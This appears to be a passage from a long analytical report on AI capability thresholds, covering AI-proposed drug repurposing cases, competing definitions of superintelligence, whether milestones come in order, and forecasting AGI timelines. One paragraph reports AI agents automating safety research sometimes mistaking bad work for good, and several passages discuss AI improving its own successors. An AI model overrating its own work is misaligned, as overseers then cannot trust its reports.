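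- A 2017 review, which Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, cites, discussed ROCK as a drug target for diseases of the retina.
- Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had searched for compounds that increase phagocytosis in these cells.
- *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* (2020) reports a study of ripasudil itself in the same type of cell, and mentions that inflammation there can lead to macular degeneration.

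FutureHouse says that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Tran that anyone in the field would have known the hypothesis was meaningful. Both can be right, because an idea may be obvious to a specialist and still go untested. Given the earlier papers, Robin's contribution was a short step, and FutureHouse itself conceded that it was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's famous move.

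People also did more than FutureHouse suggested in its announcement, which credited Robin with all the hypotheses, choices of experiment and data analyses. According to the preprint, the researchers chose the disease, decided how many candidates to test and used fluorescent beads instead of the retinal debris Robin had specified. The analysis also depended heavily on instructions written by experts. Robin still deserves most of the credit for the central idea, because none of these contributions supplied it.

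Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues updated *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) in May 2026, when the work appeared in Nature. By then the team had confirmed results in retinal cells taken from people. Robin had also proposed KL001, an experimental compound that alters the cells' daily rhythm, and FutureHouse knew of no earlier suggestion that this could improve phagocytosis. KL001 may be better evidence of an original idea than ripasudil, but it is much further from being a medicine because nobody has taken it.

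### Searching every drug against every disease

Every Cure, a US nonprofit, uses AI to score roughly 4,000 existing drugs against 18,000 diseases, or about 72 million pairs. Its co-founder, the physician David Fajgenbaum, has Castleman disease, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the body's organs. In 2014 he worked out from his own blood samples and published research that sirolimus, a transplant drug, might help him. He has been in remission since, so people do occasionally have the kind of insight Patel asked about.

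In 2025 Fajgenbaum and his colleagues described another Castleman patient, who had been close to death. An AI model had ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug, as the best candidate, and the patient went into a long remission on it. The team also found signs that the inflammatory signal adalimumab blocks was overactive in severe cases. This is encouraging, but the remission was in one patient, outside a controlled trial. Doctors were also already treating the disease by blocking a different inflammatory signal, and doctors chose to try adalimumab on this patient.

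The best-tested example dates from February 2020, before ChatGPT, when the British company BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, another arthritis drug, for COVID-19. Its researchers searched a database of medical relationships, some of which software had extracted from papers, for drugs that might stop the virus from entering cells. They picked baricitinib because it would also reduce inflammation. In the RECOVERY trial, which involved 8,156 hospital patients, 12% of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. US regulators approved it for COVID-19 in May 2022.

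Baricitinib passed every stage, but the trial doesn't show whether the original idea about viral entry was right. The drug may have worked entirely by reducing inflammation, an effect doctors already knew about. Dexamethasone also reduces inflammation, and it saved lives though it was not chosen for any effect on viral entry. Because people directed the search and made the final choice, the result counts as an insight by people using AI rather than by an AI.

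### Drugs designed by AI

A new molecule can rely on a medical link that was already known. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug developed with the help of Schrödinger's molecular simulation software, is among the most advanced drugs that people describe as AI-designed. By the end of 2025, it had succeeded in phase III trials, the large trials that come before approval. But an earlier drug had already shown that blocking the same protein helps people with psoriasis, so the software helped find a better molecule for a known purpose.

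The drug rentosertib is a better test of insight. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib to block that protein. In 2025 the company reported a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Those on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller effect or none.

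Part of the link had already been published in this case, too. In 2014, researchers found that, in lung cancer cells, a TNIK blocker interfered with a signal that also drives scarring. People chose the disease, and chemists made and tested dozens of molecules before settling on one.

| Candidate | Furthest stage reached | Earlier publication of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Binimetinib for leukaemia | Laboratory, for the new strategy | Yes, including a trial |
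| KIRA6 for leukaemia | Laboratory | The same target, but apparently not the compound |
| Vorinostat for liver fibrosis | Laboratory | Yes, for the drug class |
| Ripasudil for dry macular degeneration | Laboratory | Close, but apparently not the same proposal |
| Adalimumab for Castleman disease | One reported patient, no controlled trial | A related treatment was standard |
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | Routine use | Its effect on inflammation was known |
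| Rentosertib for lung fibrosis | Small controlled trial | Partly |

No candidate combines a clearly new link, decisive steps by the AI and a convincing trial. Rentosertib comes closest, and Robin's proposals are the best examples from a system built on language models.

### Biomedical superintelligence

Reis-Filho and Chang set a much higher standard. They define biomedical superintelligence as a system that produces new biomedical knowledge that survives testing, and turns it into better decisions for patients than the world's best experts could make with the same information. MAI-DxO would not qualify however many cases it solved, because it adds nothing to what medicine knows. An AI that found one excellent use for an old drug would not qualify either, unless it also outperformed the experts at making decisions for patients. Even a system that met this standard would not necessarily be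 superintelligent more broadly.

They would judge an AI's discovery on five points:

- whether it can be told apart from something the model retrieved or memorised
- whether the prediction is precise enough to fail
- whether the AI chose an experiment that separates rival explanations
- whether the result holds up in new data and independent laboratories
- whether it changes research or treatment

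The third point distinguishes their standard from Patel's test, which an AI could pass by reading alone. In their example, an AI notices a group of cells that appears before a cancer becomes resistant to treatment and predicts what causes it. When the first experiment contradicts the prediction, the AI revises its explanation and proposes a drug combination, which has to succeed in another laboratory and eventually in patients.

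Some evidence suggests that an AI can learn only so much from reading. In one test, two teams of AI agents reconsidered 20 important past decisions by drug companies, using only the evidence available at the time. The agents sometimes decided better than the companies had. In other cases they repeated the original mistake, because nobody had yet done the experiment that would have revealed it. A standard that includes the choice of experiments suits a system meant to run a research programme, but it is too strict for a single link between two sets of papers, since Swanson's magnesium hypothesis would fail it.

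### Waiting for the trials

If only a successful trial can confirm an insight, everyone will learn of the milestone long after an AI has reached it. Suppose an AI proposes a treatment for macular degeneration in December 2026. If laboratory work takes a year, a first trial three years and a larger trial another three, the larger trial will end in December 2033. By then the model that proposed the treatment will be obsolete, and the result will be almost no help in judging the AI systems in use at that time.

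The delay before trial results varies widely. Baricitinib had results within a year, because COVID-19 patients recovered or died within weeks and the drug's safety record was already known. Macular degeneration can take years to damage a patient's sight, so trials of treatments for it may take longer. AI may shorten a different delay, between the publication of the relevant facts and somebody connecting them, but this would not shorten the trials. Ghareeb and colleagues put this lag at 22 years for ketamine, now a treatment for depression, and ten for dabrafenib, a cancer drug that may prevent hearing loss.

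The earlier stages can arguably serve as provisional evidence. Laboratory success alone is too weak, since only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved. A dated record of the hypothesis and a thorough search of earlier work are better evidence that the idea is original, though they can't show that it is right.

One way to test an AI for medical insight is to ask it a question whose answer researchers have found but not yet published. A team at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. Before publishing, they asked Co-Scientist the same question. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs, that the DNA spreads by using the tails of many different viruses. The answer was already partly public, because the team had published a paper in 2023 about how this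 DNA takes tails from viruses. It was also an explanation, not a treatment. Still, the test assessed the AI quickly and without patients, and other laboratories with unpublished results could repeat it.

Only a clinical trial can settle whether an AI had a medical insight, but useful evidence can come earlier. A reasonable rule would recognise the milestone provisionally once a thorough search has found no earlier version of the AI's proposal and an independent laboratory has confirmed the proposal. The recognition would become final, and date from the original proposal, if a trial succeeded, and would be withdrawn if the trial failed. For this to work, developers would have to register all their systems' proposals before testing them, so that the failures are also on record.

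## Superintelligence, and whether the thresholds come in order

If an AI found a new treatment for macular degeneration and a trial confirmed that it worked, the AI would have crossed the last threshold before superintelligence. How much more capable it would still need to become depends on whom a superintelligence has to outperform.

### Definitions by comparison class

Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, quoted by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala in an online encyclopedia entry, requires a superintelligence to be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom includes social skills, so a system that discovers drugs but deals poorly with people does not qualify. His later book requires only that the system greatly exceed "humans" in virtually all domains, without specifying which humans. *AI as IA* (2025) explains that he also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence,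 such as a chess computer, which far exceeds people in one area but can't work outside it.

Whether a system counts as superintelligent can depend on small differences in wording. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an expert survey from the early 2010s that asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. A system that was unbeatable in 60% of professions would meet this definition even if it could not do the other 40% at all. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models the economics of firms that use both people and machines, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is better than every human in every productive domain. But it treats coordination as a separate ability, so a supercompetent AI could still lose to a well-run company.

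Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with an entire research field. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means doing more than 200,000 years of expert work in about one year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising as better tools made people more capable, and in the extreme case the experts could match any superintelligence by building one and letting it do the work.

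Nobody will ever run this test, but the history of the Riemann hypothesis is a rough substitute. Number theorists did not prove it between 2010 and 2020, and Levent Alpöge and Claude later did after months of work. However, far fewer than 20,000 people had been trying, and they were not coordinating. Even a clear win on one problem would leave nearly all other human activities untested.

Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it does about equally well alone and with a large group of people helping it. They reject this definition partly because it may be much harder to meet, since people who use AI themselves might still add something for a long time. They also think it could mislead people, because even if humans could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things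 that people want. That misunderstanding seems easy to avoid, and the definition has the practical advantage that a company could test it on ordinary projects by running the system with and without human help.

Other writers set a lower bar. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay by Steve Newman from the time of GPT-4, defines the term as AI that modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, including open-ended ones such as designing better AI. Newman argues that a modest advantage compounds on a complex project. If one programmer's plan has twice as many steps as another's and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. But he expects this stage to last years or even decades, because a smarter researcher still has to wait for experiments and time on expensive computers.

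The labels also overlap, so the same system could be AGI under one definition and superintelligence under another. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls a system that matches top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks "full" AGI, and reserves "superintelligence" for one that beats their combined expertise. Genewein and colleagues think that expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks is arguably a form of superintelligence.

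The economist Noah Smith goes furthest, arguing in an essay that Asia Times republished in early 2026 that superintelligence is already here. In his view, computers had long exceeded people in speed and memory, and AI has now added roughly human-level language and reasoning. Together, these abilities let AI do things no person can, such as read an entire scientific literature in minutes. Smith accepts that AI is worse than people at some tasks, but points out that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and nobody concludes from this that humans aren't intelligent.

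A reader of Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, objected that people don't normally call a system superintelligent if it is well below human level at many common-sense tasks. Another asked a scientist who had praised the essay why the scientist was still working at all if AI was superintelligent. Smith is right that an uneven system can be very powerful. But calling the AI of early 2026 superintelligent makes the word much less useful as a threshold, because it no longer distinguishes that AI from one that could outperform a whole research field.

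| Definition | Who or what the system has to beat | What an AI with one confirmed medical insight might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Every person, but only at some tasks | Nothing |
| Intermediate superintelligence | People, at an unspecified level of skill | A modest lead at almost all economically meaningful tasks, including office work |
| The expert survey | Every individual, in most professions | A large lead in more than half of professions |
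| Bostrom (1997) | The best individual in each field | A large lead in practically every field, including social skills |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | The same breadth, plus the ability to beat whole fields in far less time |
| Human obsolescence | The same system with people helping it | The ability to do everything so well that help adds nothing |

### A test for strict order

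A ladder of thresholds is strict if every system that has crossed one threshold has also crossed all the lower ones, so a single exception shows that it isn't strict. Strict order is a stronger claim than a prediction about dates, because drop-in workers might arrive before AI discoveries without being necessary for them.

One reason to expect the thresholds to come in a strict order is the idea that intelligence is a single ability. The reader who objected to Smith's usage compares this idea to certain hard problems in computer science, where a fast method for solving any one would give a fast method for all the others. If intelligence worked like that, a system able to prove a great theorem could also learn to keep a company's books. The reader thinks the comparison is false, and the record of 2026 supports that view.

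OpenAI's internal model solved the unit distance problem in May with very little human help. Nobody has published that model's results on office work, but it was probably no better than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which six months later still fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. A model in the Claude Fable family helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July, the same month that Fable 5 failed about 84% of the freelance projects it attempted. Together these cases refute the strict ladder for any demanding version of the drop-in threshold.

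If the knowledge-work threshold only requires AI to do some tasks in many jobs, AI met it well before 2026, and so before the major theorems. But AI seems to have met even the modest standard of completing 10% of whole freelance projects later. On the Remote Labor Index, the first published result above 10% came in July, two months after the unit distance proof.

The defender could also point out that models did well on GDPval before they proved famous conjectures. But Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) uses GDPval as its example of why complex benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

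In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 post on software engineering (SWE) from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt offers an explanation for the uneven results. He estimated that, as of March 1, public models had an even chance of completing easily checked software projects that would take a person between a month and several years, if the projects needed no new ideas. This was around 20 times the length they could manage on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the length was two to three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

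The difference comes from how the AI works on such projects. It writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails and repeats. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. In each of two very large projects, Greenblatt's agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. When he used similar agents to automate research on AI safety, the biggest obstacle was the agents' poor judgment, since they sometimes mistook bad work for good work.

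If Greenblatt is right, the best guide to what AI will do next is how easily someone can check the work. Every threshold includes some work that is easy to check and some that is hard. An accountant reconciles figures, which a program can check, but also judges whether a client's explanation is believable. A mathematician proves theorems but also decides which ones are worth proving. AI can therefore make progress on all the thresholds at once without completing the lowest.

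### Medical insight as a kind of discovery

A medical insight is new, true and important knowledge, so an AI that takes the decisive steps towards one has made a discovery. An AI therefore cannot reach the threshold of medical insight before that of discovery. This order follows only from medical insight being a kind of discovery, and does not show that it takes more intelligence than other kinds.

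There is some reason to think medical insight takes less intelligence than scientific discovery. Don Swanson found the link between magnesium and migraine by searching the literature, while the Riemann hypothesis has defeated some of the best mathematicians for more than 160 years. Yet AI has helped prove new mathematical theorems and still has no clearly original treatment that has passed a convincing trial.

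The main difference is the work that follows the idea. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett review 14 tasks the US Department of Labor lists for medical scientists. They judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of them, such as writing papers and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI can suggest a treatment without doing any of this work, but someone has to do much of it to find out whether the suggestion is right.

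Slow trials probably also make AI worse at coming up with medical ideas, because they produce few results to train on. So medical insight may well be harder for today's AI, even if it would not be for a person who had read everything.

Automated laboratories could narrow the gap. Smith describes a project that connected GPT-5 to a laboratory, where it could propose experiments and use the results to choose the next ones. The project cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Faster experiments would speed up the early stages of drug research, but not clinical trials. Medical insight is therefore better treated as a kind of discovery, like mathematical discovery but slower to test, than as a higher threshold.

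### Research first or broad automation first

The ladder also implies that each threshold leads to the next, with AI spreading through ordinary jobs, then transforming research, and finally becoming superintelligent. Many forecasters expect AI to automate AI research first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI able to do this research could improve its successors, which would do the research better still, and that this feedback might outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years as a possible result. On this account, superintelligence could arrive before AI had replaced most accountants, so knowledge work, the ladder's first threshold, might be among the last that AI crosses.

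*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a forum reply to Erdil and Barnett, gives five reasons why AI research might be among the first remote jobs to go:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even if the AI is expensive to run.
- Extra intelligence seems to make more difference in research than in most jobs.
- Research can tolerate many failures, because what counts is the best idea. A surgeon has to be reliable every time.
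- Few regulations require a human to do the work.
- AI companies know this job better than any other and have private records of how their staff do it.

Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite order. They argue that a researcher needs to plan long projects, operate software, work with colleagues and often handle equipment, so any AI that can do the whole job will already be able to do most others. They also think there is more money in ordinary work. By their estimate, research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

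Their objection to the feedback loop is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and AI experiments need computers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, s. In a standard model that gives researchers and computing power equal weight, the speed of research is

speed = (½R^r + ½C^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

R is the number of researchers and C is the amount of computing power, both relative to today. If s is 1, the formula becomes √(R × C). Erdil and Barnett mention an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. The table shows what happens if AI adds researchers while computing power stays the same.

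| Researchers | Speed of research if s = 0.7 | Speed of research if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 4.5 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | No limit |

If the manufacturing figure applied to AI research, even unlimited researchers could make it only five times as fast, which would probably be too little for an explosion. But AI research may be quite unlike manufacturing, and Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of its figure, on which the dispute heavily depends.

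The discoveries of 2026 don't refute Erdil and Barnett, who wrote about AI taking over a researcher's whole job. A system can prove a theorem without being able to plan a research programme or supervise a student. Their argument supports expecting AI to take over ordinary jobs before the whole job of a scientist, but not before it makes individual discoveries. The argument is also weaker for AI research than for medicine, because AI research doesn't need wet-lab experiments.

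Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, raises a different problem for the research-first account. He argues that even if AI fully automated AI research, it would not quickly become superintelligent in other fields, because it would have nothing to practise on. There is plenty of writing about how to negotiate a deal or run a company, but little record of the actual steps. Reed compares learning from such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He thinks simulations would not solve this, because automated researchers could not tell whether a simulated customer behaved like a real one. He argues that AI would have to work throughout the economy before it could become superintelligent in these fields.

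Reed's argument is strongest for work that depends on what customers and rivals will do, which nobody can look up in advance. It is less convincing for skills that people pick up quickly in a new job. An AI that learned as quickly might need only a few weeks in each job rather than years of deployment across the economy. Reed replies that developers could not perfect such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on, which is plausible but unproven.

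Neither account has come true yet. In Epoch AI's experiment, AI could not match a recent training method that humans had developed. AI has also not taken over most ordinary jobs.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Part of this dispute comes from using "automated" for several different stages. Ajeya Cotra separates three of them in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a post on Planned Obsolescence from early 2026. She asks what would happen to a sector's output if everyone in it stopped working, and what would happen if all the AI stopped instead.

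- Adequacy is the point at which AI can produce something without people, however slowly.
- Parity is the point at which losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the point at which output would rise if the people left.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors greatly raise yields but still need people to run them. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner now adds cost but no skill. The invented figures below show how an AI laboratory might pass through the stages, with the combined output of people and AI always set at 100.

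| Stage | Output without AI | Output without people |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 60 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 50 | 2 |
| Parity | 30 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 5 | 103 |

The two losses need not add up to 100%, since people and AI make each other more productive. At parity in this example, removing the people would still cut output by 60%, so a laboratory could reach parity while its staff remained very useful. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point where removing the people would cut output by less than 25%, which is somewhat beyond parity.

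She applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. When she wrote, she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, but she would not have been totally shocked to learn it had. Nobody would notice the moment, because no company hands its research to AI that can only just manage it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. AI with those abilities would then learn the physical skills needed for production.

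Greenblatt reports Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in production. His own are early 2031 and late 2034, though his version of the production milestone also requires AI to be more valuable than people for winning wars.

Cotra's sequence mostly follows the research-first account, but her definitions do not depend on it. AI could reach supremacy in research and remain incapable of production if robots proved hard to build. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI that could sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. They discuss, among other things, the limits of today's humanoid robots and the practical knowledge that workers have never written down.

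Supremacy in every sector would be a slightly stricter condition than the human obsolescence that Genewein and colleagues describe, because human involvement would have to make results worse, not merely fail to improve them.

### The order that survives

Within a single sector, Cotra's stages come in a strict order, provided that AI is useful and people could produce something without it. Supremacy implies parity because, if output rises when people leave but falls when AI is removed, losing the people does less damage than losing the AI. Parity implies adequacy because, if output without people is higher than output without AI, and output without AI is above zero, then output without people is also above zero.

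Across fields, only some pairs of thresholds have an order. Mathematicians call this a partial order.

| If an AI has reached | Has it also reached | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it | The ability to do nearly all knowledge work | Yes, though "virtually all" tasks leaves room for a few exceptions |
| Superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it | The ability to make discoveries | Yes, because research fields are part of what it has to beat |
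| Medical insight, with its own decisive steps | Discovery | Yes, by definition |
| Discovery | The ability to take over half of knowledge jobs | Not necessarily, as the AI results of 2026 show |
| Medical insight | The ability to take over half of knowledge jobs | Not necessarily, since finding one link requires few office skills |
| The ability to take over 90% of knowledge jobs | Discovery | Not necessarily, because research could fall in the other 10% |

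Superintelligence comes last if it is defined broadly enough. Under the old survey's definition it does not, because a system could beat everyone in 60% of professions and still be unable to take over 90% of knowledge jobs. Drop-in work and discovery are not ordered either, so either could come first. An AI that could do every knowledge job would have to make discoveries, since research is a knowledge job, but an AI that met only a weaker version of the threshold might not.

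Within each field, AI also tends to manage routine problems before famous ones and easily checked work before work that needs judgment, but this pattern is looser and has exceptions. In June 2026, a month after OpenAI's model settled an 80-year-old conjecture, the best model still failed three or four of the ten smaller problems on the First Proof test.

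## Forecasting with thresholds

Two forecasters can predict the same date for a threshold and still expect different things to happen. To find out later who was right, they need a resolution criterion, a written rule for judging whether the event has occurred.

### Writing a question that can be judged

Two judges could disagree about whether AI will make a major medical discovery by 2030 without either misreading the question. One could answer that it already has, because US regulators approved baricitinib for COVID-19 in 2022 after a British company's software had helped identify it as a treatment. The other could object that people made the final choice of drug.

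A better version of the question is whether a trial will show, by the end of 2030, that an AI system found a new use for a drug. The answer is yes only if the case meets every rule in this table.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | A computer program named both the drug and the disease, and its developer registered the proposal with an outside body before anyone tested it. |
| Allowed help | People may choose the disease and supply published papers, but may not suggest the drug, its class or its target. The drug must be among the program's ten highest-ranked proposals. |
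| Novelty | Two medical librarians search papers, patents and trial registries, and find no earlier document that proposes the drug, or another of its class, for that disease by name. |
| Test | A randomized, placebo-controlled trial with at least 200 patients finds a statistically significant benefit on the main outcome it registered in advance. |
| Judge | Three doctors, named when the question opens and without financial ties to the developer, decide by majority. |
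| Deadline | The trial's results are public by midnight UTC on December 31, 2030. |
| Missing evidence | If the developer registered no proposal, the answer is no. |

It helps to test such a rule on past cases. Baricitinib does not qualify because people directed the search. Robin's proposal of ripasudil for macular degeneration is harder to judge because earlier papers came close to it. The words "by name" partly resolve this, since a review that discussed the drug's class only for retinal disease in general would not count as an earlier proposal.

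The new version is narrower. It drops the word "major", so a small benefit for a mild rash would count. It also depends on the speed of trials, so a "no" in 2030 would be weak evidence about what AI can do. A forecaster interested in AI's ability could add an earlier question, such as whether an independent laboratory will confirm a registered proposal by the end of 2028.

Even carefully written forecasting questions can become unanswerable or be misread. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' power to persuade people, but OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025, so the question had no answer. Another asked for AI companies' "annualized" revenue, meaning the current rate of sales scaled up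 to a year, and a few forecasters seem to have predicted the year's total instead. A question should therefore define its units and state what happens if the test changes or disappears.

Companies' predictions also often need rewriting before they can be tested. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this in a falsifiable form and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

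A forecast can also be conditional. Scott Alexander's estimates apply only if there is no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. If governments stopped AI development in 2027, a missed date would not show that he had been wrong about the technology.

### Forecasting by gaps

In his June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated a date for AGI and then several gaps that start from it.

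| Estimate | What it measures | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Date of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | From AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | None given |
| Superhuman gap | From AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though perhaps a different AI in each | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
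| "Bostromian" gap | From AGI until an AI in control of laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

He leaves out the 75% figure for diffusion because he expects other changes to have made the idea obsolete by then. His ten-year median starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far. The gap could be shorter still if AI installs itself and trains staff, and longer if regulators hold it back.

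Alexander bases his estimate of the superhuman gap partly on chess and Go, where programs went from beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. These games may be a poor guide to fields in which one bad lapse ruins the work. He acknowledges the risk that AI will be far above experts in some respects and foolish in others.

The table gives a rough chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2030. One way to get there is for AGI to arrive by the end of 2027 and for diffusion to take less than three years:

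0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or about 6%

Multiplying is correct only if the two events are independent, and they may not be. AGI might come early because AI had sped up AI research, and an AI capable of that might also be unusually good at installing itself. If early AGI raised the chance of a short gap to 40%, the combined probability would be 10%. If it instead caught companies and regulators unprepared, and the chance of a short gap fell to 10%, the combined probability would be 2.5%.

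Under independence, 6% is also a lower bound, because the same outcome could come about in other ways. For example, AGI could arrive in early 2029 and spread within a year. If Alexander's 25% for 2028 to 2034 is divided evenly over those years, and the chance of a gap under three years is divided evenly too, AGI arriving in 2028, 2029 or 2030 adds about 1.3 percentage points, for a total between 7% and 8%.

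It is tempting to add the medians as well. AGI by 2034 plus ten years of diffusion would give 2044 as the median date for AI doing half of the jobs. But the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. Imagine two independent delays, each equally likely to last 1, 4 or 40 years. Each has a median of 4, which suggests a total of 8. The nine equally likely totals are

2, 5, 5, 8, **41**, 41, 44, 44, 80

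and the middle one is 41. Long delays have this effect because one of them is enough to make the total long. Alexander's estimates have long tails too, so his implied median is probably later than 2044.

His most likely scenario is much earlier, with AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. This is consistent with his medians because a distribution with a long tail of late dates peaks before its median.

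Alexander also concludes that superhuman AI will arrive before ordinary AGI has finished spreading in most of the futures he imagines, because the median of the first gap is shorter (four years against ten). Comparing medians does not prove this. But superhuman AI comes first about 65% of the time if the two gaps are independent, the probability is spread evenly within each band of his table, and either gap is equally likely to be shorter when both exceed ten years. His conclusion then holds, though by a smaller margin than the medians might suggest.

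### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly drops the term AGI and uses five narrower milestones.

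| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all AI research and development, which makes human researchers obsolete. |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one. |
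| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. |

The Automated Coder is Ajeya Cotra's "parity" applied to programming. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would cross even the strictest version of the knowledge-work threshold, because it could do all white-collar work.

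The model works in three stages. It first estimates when AI will automate coding, using trends in AI abilities, computing power and the number of human researchers. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the last stage, AI improves itself. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to get a spread of dates.

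A great deal depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes faster than the one before. Let the first doubling take six months, and let each later one take b times as long as its predecessor. If b is 0.7, the total time for any number of doublings stays below

6 / (1 − 0.7) = 20 months

until the AI runs into some physical limit. If b is 1.2, the first five doublings take almost four years and the tenth alone takes about two and a half. In the December 2025 version of the model, b was 1.2 in the median case if research taste was the only thing improving. It was below 1 in 38% of simulations, so a runaway acceleration was neither the expected outcome nor a remote one.

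For coding, the model at first relied on METR's time horizons. The trouble was that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other measures, AI company revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so the time until the milestone is

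months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is uplift today, U is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to May 2028.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |
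| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |

AI Futures Project considered all the figures in the first column. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this estimate was biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. The choice between these measurements moves the date by two and a half years.

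### How the project's dates have moved

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the group had postponed its forecast, often comparing the most likely year in the original scenario, 2027, with a later median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for AGI, by which they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI. These medians moved later during 2025, but by less than the newspapers' comparison suggested, and then moved earlier in 2026.

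| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
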